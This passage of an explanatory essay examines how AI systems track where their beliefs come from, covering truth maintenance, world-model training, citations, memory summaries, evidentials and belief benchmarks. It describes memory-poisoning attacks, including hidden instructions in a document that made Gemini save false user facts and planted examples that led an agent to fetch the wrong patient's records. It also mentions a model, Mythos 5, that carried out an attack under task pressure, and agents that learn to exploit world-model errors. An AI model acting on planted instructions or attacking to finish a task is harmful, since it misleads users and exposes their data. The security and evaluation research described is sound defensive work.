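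They copied all six beliefs into a new context for a story. The program read two sentences of historical fiction, which said that Lincoln was tall in 1860 and was elected in 1868. The first caused no contradiction. From the second, the program inferred that Lincoln was alive in 1868, which contradicted its earlier conclusion that he was dead by then. It traced the contradiction to beliefs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the sentence about the election, and prompted its operator to choose which of these to drop. The operator dropped the belief about the assassination, but only in the story's context.

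When the program returned to the real-world context, it still held that Lincoln was assassinated. It then tried to add the claims it had read to that context. The claim about 1868 caused a contradiction, so the operator left it out. The claim that Lincoln was tall contradicted nothing the program already held, so it became a belief about the real Lincoln.

That is sensible in this case, since people do learn real facts from historical novels. But the rule for moving claims out of a story accepts any claim that doesn't conflict with what the reader already believes, so a reader with fewer beliefs will accept more. If the novel had said that Lincoln kept a pet fox, the program would have believed that too. The quarantine therefore depends on the program's general knowledge. The operator also did a surprising amount of the work. The program found the six candidates by itself, but a person chose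 to drop the assassination rather than, say, the rule that the dead stay dead, which a ghost story would have needed to drop.

### Training on imagined experience

These programs store sentences that people wrote for them. Other systems learn from their own predictions. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. Practising in the real world is slow and can be dangerous, so engineers train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. The agent then practises on sequences that the world model generates. This is constructive imagining without a make-believe attitude.

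*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. Dyna alternates between taking steps in the real environment and updating on imagined steps drawn from a learned model. In the later Dreamer systems, the policy learns entirely from imagined sequences, although the world model still learns from real ones. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), the second version of Dreamer was the first agent with a learned world model to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games.

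In Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the researchers introduce Dreamer 4, which Timor and colleagues still counted as state of the art in May 2026. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. It had only a fixed collection of recordings. Its training has three phases:

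1. The world model learns from recorded video, some of it paired with the player's actions, to predict what comes next.
2. The researchers continue this training and add small output networks, called heads, that learn from the recordings to predict the player's actions and the rewards.
3. The researchers freeze the main network. Starting from moments in the recordings, it generates imagined play, and only the policy and a head that estimates future reward go on learning.

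In the third phase, imagined sequences can change what the agent does but not what the world model predicts, because training no longer updates the world model. A pretending child also keeps pretence separate from belief, but the child stops acting on the pretence once the game is over, whereas the agent practises in imagination in order to change its later behaviour. The training procedure distinguishes imagined frames from recorded ones, but nothing inside an imagined frame marks it as imagined, and the finished policy has no record of which habits came from recordings and which from imagined practice.

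Hafner and colleagues also keep the agent's goals out of its predictions. The part of the network that represents the current task can read everything else, but nothing else can read it. The world model's forecasts therefore depend on the actions taken and not directly on what the agent is trying to achieve. Mythos 5 had no such barrier, and its wish to finish the task seems to have affected its judgement of what was real. (I use "wish" loosely.)

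### Exploiting errors in the world model

A policy trained on a world model's predictions can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the recordings used to train the model rarely show a player walking into lava, and the model wrongly predicts that crossing it is harmless. An agent that practises in imagination will find that it reaches the diamonds sooner by crossing the lava. Training strengthens this habit as if the imagined reward were real, and more imagined practice strengthens it further.

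Timor and colleagues work out how far such errors can mislead an agent. They compare the *return* that a policy would earn in reality with the return it earns in imagination. A return is the sum of all future rewards, with each step's reward multiplied by a further factor γ, so that later rewards count for less. Under certain conditions,

gap ≤ ε<sub>rew</sub> / (1 − γ) + *K* ε<sub>dyn</sub>

where

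*K* = γ*L*<sub>r</sub>(1 + *L*<sub>π</sub>) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*L*<sub>f</sub>(1 + *L*<sub>π</sub>))]

Here ε<sub>rew</sub> is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε<sub>dyn</sub> is the largest error in any predicted next state. The *L*s measure how much a small change in the input can change the next state (*L*<sub>f</sub>), the reward (*L*<sub>r</sub>) and the chosen action (*L*<sub>π</sub>).

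For example, take γ = 0.9, *L*<sub>r</sub> = *L*<sub>π</sub> = 1 and *L*<sub>f</sub> = 0.5. An error of 0.01 in the rewards can shift the return by at most 0.1, but an error of 0.01 in the predicted states can shift it by up to 1.8, because each wrong state is the starting point for the next prediction. If *L*<sub>f</sub> is 0.25 instead, differences between states fade faster and the limit falls to about 0.33.

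The formula uses the largest error anywhere rather than the average, which is the right choice when training searches for whatever earns the most imagined reward. A world model that is accurate almost everywhere may still be badly wrong in one region, and training may steer the policy there. The formula gives a worst-case limit, which held in all 525 simulated setups that the researchers tried but was typically about 65 times the real gap. The formula applies only when γ*L*<sub>f</sub>(1 + *L*<sub>π</sub>) is less than 1, and what happens otherwise is an open question.

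Random errors in the predicted rewards do less damage than consistent ones. When the predicted reward for an action is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but correct on average, the errors cancel out over many imagined sequences. Timor and colleagues show that averaging can't remove the bias if the prediction is always too high.

An agent like Dyna can correct its world model because it keeps acting in the real environment. If it tries the lava and loses, it adds the failure to the data from which the model learns. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction while it trains, so Hafner and colleagues keep its behavior close to the recordings by penalizing the new policy for choosing very different actions from a frozen copy of the second-phase policy. This makes the agent less likely to enter situations missing from the world model's training data, though it presumably also makes it harder to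 discover a good strategy that no recorded player used. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames that the world model takes as input, so that small errors in its own output affect the next prediction less.

### Citations and source-aware training

A language model can't look up where a sentence in its weights came from, so developers often give it documents to read as it answers. In *retrieval*, a program divides a collection of documents into passages and gives each one an identifier. For each question, the program finds the most relevant passages and puts them in the context. The model then writes an answer with the identifiers after its claims.

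The software has an exact record of which passages it gave the model. But the model writes citations the same way it writes everything else, so nothing guarantees that a claim came from the passage cited for it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four early search services. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those services are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about today's, but checking sentences against their citations is still the right method.

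A citation can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. Suppose the model learned the boiling point of ethanol in training, writes it down, and then attaches a retrieved passage that gives the same figure. The passage is enough for a reader to check the figure. To find out where the model got it, a researcher would have to remove the passage, or change the figure in it, and ask again.

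*Source-aware training* tries to link the knowledge stored in a model's weights to its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and trained a model on the text and identifier together. They then trained it on questions whose answers cited the right identifier. The model learned to cite other documents that had appeared only in the first stage, but it needed varied versions of the documents to do this well. The researchers tested it on invented biographies, which are much tidier than web text.

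An identifier produced in this way is a prediction and can be wrong in the same way as the answer, but it is still useful because someone can fetch the document and read it. It will be more useful for obscure facts, where the model is most likely to make something up, than for common ones, where many documents could be named equally well.

### How "may move to Oslo" becomes "lives in Oslo"

Agents that work for someone over weeks need to carry information from one session to the next, and most do it by saving notes. A *provenance tag* is a stored label that gives an item's source and status. A well-tagged note might contain the claim, who made it and when, and whether it is established, possible or only inferred.

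Suppose a user mentions in March that she may move to Oslo if her partner gets a job there. The agent saves this correctly. Its software later condenses old notes to save space, and each summary reasonably shortens the one before it.

| Stage | Stored text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| First note | User said on 3 March that she may move to Oslo if her partner gets a job there | nothing |
| First summary | User may move to Oslo | the date and the condition |
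| Second summary | User is moving to Oslo | the doubt |
| Third summary | User lives in Oslo | the future |

In May she asks for a dentist. The agent recommends one in Oslo and saves a new note: "Recommended a dentist near user's home in Oslo." The memory now has two entries that agree, and in a later session the agent could reasonably take the second as confirmation of the first. De Kleer's labels would have prevented this. Both entries rest on the same remark, so both would be labeled with the same assumption, and the system would withdraw them together when the user mentioned that her partner had turned the job down. In a memory made of plain sentences, correcting one entry leaves the other in place.

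Even a careful summary has to leave something out, and "may", "if" and "she said" are easily dropped because they are short and seem to add little. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested each stage of memory systems separately. They found that the systems tend to introduce errors when they extract notes from a conversation and when they update them, and that these errors build up and reach the answers. Checking only the final answer would not show where an error came in.

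The same thing probably matters in longer and riskier work. Mythos 5's readiness to admit possible harm also changed sharply after the software summarized its record, and an agent's caution shouldn't depend on how its software happened to shorten its notes.

### Planted entries

People can also put false entries into an agent's memory on purpose. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini, which could save facts about its users. He asked Gemini to summarize a document in which he had hidden instructions to save certain false claims the next time the user typed a word such as "yes". When he typed one, Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old, believed the earth was flat and lived in the Matrix. This is a problem for provenance because the claims came from the document, but Gemini saved them in response to something the user typed. A simple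 rule of trusting whatever the user triggers would not have blocked them.

Some agents save past tasks and reuse them as examples. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted false examples in such memories by sending ordinary-looking requests, without access to the memory itself. Most attempts to plant an example succeeded. In one setting, an agent answered questions about medical records, and the planted examples led it to fetch one patient's data when someone asked about another. The agent had produced the false examples itself, so a tag reading "from the agent's own past work" would have been accurate and made them look more trustworthy.

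*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) retested the attack under more realistic conditions and found it much less effective when the memory already contained plenty of genuine records, which compete with the planted ones. It also tested a defense that gave each entry a trust score and ignored entries scoring below a threshold. The threshold was hard to set because the system rejected everything when it was too strict and accepted false entries when it was too loose.

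### Wrong tags and ignored tags

Software can assign some tags reliably because it records which tool returned a result, which account sent a message and when. Deciding whether the content is a fact, a plan or a joke takes interpretation, so developers usually leave that to a language model, often the same one that wrote the note. A model that misreads "may move" as "is moving" will also tag the entry as established. The tag then does harm because it gives a later session less reason to check the entry.

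A correct tag may still have no effect on the model that reads it. Slocum and colleagues' warning notices mostly failed to stop a model from learning the false claims beneath them. In the replays of the AISI incident, adding facts to Mythos 5's summary didn't stop its attack either, while an outright prohibition usually did. This was one model in one situation, under pressure to finish a task, but it suggests that describing an entry's status may have less effect than telling the model what to do with the entry.

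The older systems didn't have this problem because the problem solver couldn't override the truth maintenance system. When {B, W} became a nogood, that system removed it from every label, which left the conclusion that the lamp lights without support. Developers can similarly put an agent's check in ordinary software outside the model. A program that books removal vans can refuse any address tagged "possible", even if the model presents it as certain. But it will still send a van to Oslo if the user's address there is tagged "confirmed", even if the tag is wrong.

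## Saying whether an answer is remembered, inferred or imagined

An agent's memory may tag a claim as only possible, but the person asking sees only the answer. The wording can show what the answer is based on only if the language has words for the different sources and the system chooses among them according to where each claim actually came from. Many human languages mark these sources in their grammar, but their speakers still make mistakes about where their claims came from.

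### Endings that mark a source

An English speaker can say "Ali played" whether she watched him or heard about it from his mother, but a Turkish speaker has to mark the difference with a verb ending. She says *Ali oynadı* if she witnessed him playing and *Ali oynamış* if she heard about it or worked it out (Ünal, Pinto and colleagues, *Monitoring sources of event memories*, 2016). Linguists call such a marker an evidential. In Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, a speaker says *parashanmi* ("it is raining") if she can see the rain, *parashansi* if someone told her, and *parashanchá* if she is guessing.

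*Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013) reports that about a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something. It notes that Turkish speakers use the *-mış* ending for inference and hearsay, and also for surprising discoveries, jokes, folktales and dreams. The ending therefore separates what a speaker witnessed from everything else, but does not by itself separate an inference from a rumour or a story.

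Having to mark the source of their knowledge doesn't seem to make people better at identifying it. Ünal and colleagues tested Turkish and English speakers on events they had seen happen and events they had only inferred from the visible aftermath. Both groups sometimes reported having seen events they had inferred, particularly when the aftermath was close to direct evidence of the event. They made this mistake even when the researchers asked specifically about the source, and the pattern of errors was the same in both languages. A Turkish speaker who makes this mistake could presumably use the witnessed ending sincerely for something she never saw.

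Tosun and colleagues even found a disadvantage for Turkish speakers, who were worse at recognizing sentences they had read in the non-witnessed form and often misremembered them as witnessed. English speakers remembered both kinds equally well. But as Ünal and colleagues point out, the two groups were not doing the same task. The English readers only had to remember whether a sentence contained a word like "allegedly", whereas the Turkish readers had to remember which of two short endings it had.

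The evidence from children is mixed. *The acquisition of evidentiality in Turkish* found that children between five and seven used the endings appropriately but were only beginning to grasp that the endings mark evidence. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* found that Turkish three- and four-year-olds who used the witnessed ending well were also better at source monitoring. Learning the grammar may train source monitoring, or children may simply need that skill to use the ending well.

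### What an unmarked statement implies

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true of anyone in a windowless office, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle, now known as Moore's paradox, in 1942. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since someone else could sensibly say of the same office worker, "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it."

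Moore argued that someone who asserts a thing implies that she believes or knows it. A speaker who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it" presents herself as believing that it is raining and then denies that she does. The clash disappears when she isn't asserting anything, for example when she reads the words from a worksheet or supposes them for the sake of argument. The linguist Martina Faller found that it also disappears with the Quechua hearsay ending. A speaker can say *parashansi* ("it is raining, I'm told") and add that she doesn't believe it, because she has only passed on a report.

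When a speaker makes a statement without marking it as a guess, listeners assume she believes it. A language model that doesn't mark its guesses therefore sounds like a person who is sure of her facts, whether or not the model has any beliefs.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognize Moore's paradox. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences attributed to a character called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". For comparison, they included sensible sentences ending in "but that's okay" and contradictory ones ending in "but it isn't". Overall, the models rated the Moorean sentences between the other two kinds, as people do.

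Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often, so the models had not simply memorized a bad string of words. They also responded to what Robin was doing. When she was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of these sentences rose by 53 percentage points in models that wrote out their reasoning and by 40 in models that didn't. The same change raised acceptance of the sensible sentences by only 6 and 15 points respectively.

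The researchers then asked whether the models reached these verdicts by thinking about the speaker. A listener who does so can follow this rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say the sentence in a particular situation, the last term is zero, and a listener who hears her say it should rule that situation out. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she had said it.

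The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Most models judged that she would say "The skywalk is not safe" and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when told she had said the Moorean sentence, many accepted this situation as an explanation. Without written reasoning, models accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the figure rose to between 27 and 58 per cent.

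Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. In support of this, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. But the test sorts every rating into "possible" or "not possible", and someone who has just heard a very odd sentence may reasonably consider explanations that she would otherwise dismiss. The mismatch is good evidence that the models don't apply the rule strictly, but weaker evidence that they don't think about the speaker at all.

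### "Do I believe that?"

KaBLE, the best-known test of whether models separate belief from fact, also concerns other people's beliefs. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced it in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published results for 24 models in 2025. The test has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine. Half the sentences are true, and the researchers altered the other half to make them false.

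The task that attracted the most attention asks the model, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when X was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

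Newer models recognized 95 per cent of false beliefs when the question was about someone like James or Mary, compared with 62.6 per cent when the user said "I". The models therefore seem to understand that someone can believe a falsehood, because without that understanding they would also fail when asked about Mary.

The models may instead have been correcting the user. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth. A good teacher might say the same, but would also answer the question. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, does not object to the correction but wants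 the system to register the speaker's belief first.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten open models. In about 43 per cent of the written reasoning they sampled, the model checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time if they made this check and 75.8 per cent if they did not. The researchers then told the models that the job was "not fact checking" but answering a question about the user's stated belief. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", this raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. Requiring a fact check instead lowered it to 37.2 per cent.

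The correction explanation is probably right for most of these errors, though the instruction's effect may be exaggerated. The right answer is always yes, so a model that stopped checking facts and agreed with everything would score 100 per cent. A separate experiment on one small Llama model is evidence against simple agreement. When the researchers reduced the model's attention to the claim as it answered, it recognized 71 per cent of false beliefs, up from 59, and still rejected 80 per cent of the false claims, down from 83, when asked if they were true. The same method did little or nothing for the other nine models.

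Newer models aren't reliably better. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average gap between true and false first-person beliefs as 38.6 per cent for models released before GPT-4o and 34.3 per cent for GPT-4o and later models. In one of Nguyen and Salim's checks, a Qwen 3.5 model from 2026 recognized only 33 per cent of false beliefs, while the older Llama 3.3 70B recognized 93 per cent. With the instruction, the Qwen model recognized 96 per cent. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' current closed models, which may do much better.

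The largest gap in the study, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember that X. Do I vaguely remember that X?" The models' errors here are partly excusable because "remember" normally implies that X is true, so a strict speaker might deny that anyone remembers a falsehood. This doesn't excuse their errors with "believe", which has no such implication.

### Reporting someone else's state and one's own

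In KaBLE, "I" refers to the user, and a model can get every item right from the user's words "I believe". To write "I recall" correctly about its own answer, a model needs information about whether the claim came from its weights, the context or a calculation, which may not appear anywhere in the text. So a model could score perfectly on KaBLE and still mislabel everything it says. A model with excellent access to its own states could also fail KaBLE by correcting users instead of acknowledging what they believe.

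The Moore's paradox experiments have the same limit, since their questions are only about Robin. To test a model's own markers, an experimenter needs to establish independently how the model produced the answer. Sutradhar and Roger could do this when their model "remembered" that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, because they had put the date in its prompt.

### Stated confidence

Confidence is the easiest marker for developers to test, because it comes as a number or a word like "probably". Stated confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, claims made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. It is *faithful* if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers can estimate with measures such as semantic entropy.

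A model can be faithful without being calibrated. The model trained to say that cakes should be baked at 450°F could faithfully say "I'm certain", because it consistently gives the same wrong answer. If a model names a different sport for Michael Batkin each time it is asked, "definitely" is unfaithful even when the answer is correct.

Some 2026 results suggest that what models say often poorly reflects what they know. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test of source memory, average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often fail to object to a false claim in a request for information, even when they can identify it as false if asked to verify it. When they do object, they mix agreement with disagreement, so the user may miss the correction. They also object less to a claim that the user attributes to a textbook than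 to one attributed to a friend. A reader therefore can't assume that a model accepts a claim just because it doesn't challenge it.

Training can encourage false confidence. Pablo Haya, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, cites an OpenAI study arguing that models guess because the usual tests reward confident answers over admissions of ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance would.

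One remedy is to score the stated confidence as well. Let *c* be the confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which meteorologists devised for weather forecasts, gives a penalty of (*c* − *y*)². If answers of this kind are right a fraction *p* of the time, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

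The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the average penalty is lowest when *c* equals *p*. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, its average penalty is 0.3625 at a stated confidence of 95 per cent and 0.24 at 60 per cent.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* found that models can improve with training of this general kind. But a penalty based on right and wrong answers trains calibration, not faithfulness. A model could reduce this penalty by learning that it usually answers questions about obscure athletes incorrectly, without consulting its own uncertainty about the particular athlete.

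### "I recall" and "I am assuming"

Scoring confidence also doesn't make "I recall" accurate, since a remembered answer and a calculated one can both warrant 90 per cent confidence. To train a model to use the phrase correctly, developers would need answers whose origin they had fixed in advance, such as a figure that appears only in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment shows that rewards can change how models report their sources, although the rewards in that experiment taught a model to stop citing the prompt. Rewarding correct reports might work, or the model might learn only which kinds of question usually call for "I recall".

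"I am assuming" is easier to check than "I recall" because it is partly a commitment about what comes next. If a model writes "assuming nobody opened the door" and two paragraphs later states the conclusion without an "if", a careful reader can see that the commitment was broken. "I recall" describes something that has already happened inside the model and may have left no trace in the rest of the answer.

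### One question answered twice

Suppose a householder heard someone in her garden at midnight. She tells her agent that the back door closed at 23:40:10, according to a log that stops at 23:45, and asks whether an intruder could have come in that way. The agent might answer:

> The lock bolts itself after thirty seconds, so the door was locked from 23:40:40. Nobody opened it again before midnight, so he would have needed a key. He tried the handle, gave up and went round to the kitchen window.

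All of this sounds equally well established. With its claims marked, the answer might read:

> I recall that this lock bolts itself after thirty seconds, but I haven't checked the manual. From that figure and your log, I infer that the door was locked from 23:40:40. Your log stops at 23:45. If nobody opened the door after that, he would have needed a key. Here is an invented example of what might have happened next: he tries the handle, gives up and goes round to the kitchen window.

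The agent could produce the marked version just by imitating careful writers, so each mark needs evidence from outside the answer.

| Claim | Mark | Evidence that would justify the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The lock bolts after thirty seconds | Recalled | The figure is nowhere in the context. The model gives it consistently for this lock, but doesn't give it for a lock that doesn't exist. |
| The door was locked from 23:40:40 | Inferred | If the log says 23:42:10 instead, the answer changes to 23:42:40. |
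| Nobody opened the door after 23:45 | Supposed | The agent doesn't save this as a fact. If a new log entry shows the door opening at 23:55, it withdraws the conclusion about the key. |
| He tried the handle and went to the window | Invented | No evidence supports it, and deleting it changes nothing else in the answer or in what the agent does. |

Asking about a nonexistent lock helps detect guesses. A model that answers "thirty seconds" for any lock, real or not, is giving a typical figure and should say so. A better test would be to train a copy of the model without the manufacturer's manual and see whether its answer changes, but that would cost far too much for a single question about a door lock.

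Researchers need to check how the agent uses the invented detail after the conversation ends. If the agent later tells the police that the intruder tried the handle, it has treated the detail as a fact, regardless of how it labeled the detail in its answer.

A claim can be correctly marked as remembered and still be false. If the householder looks up the manual and finds that the lock takes sixty seconds, the model remembered the wrong figure. But she can see which later claim depended on it, and change 23:40:40 to 23:41:10. That is still well before midnight, so if nobody opened the door after 23:45, the intruder would have needed a key.
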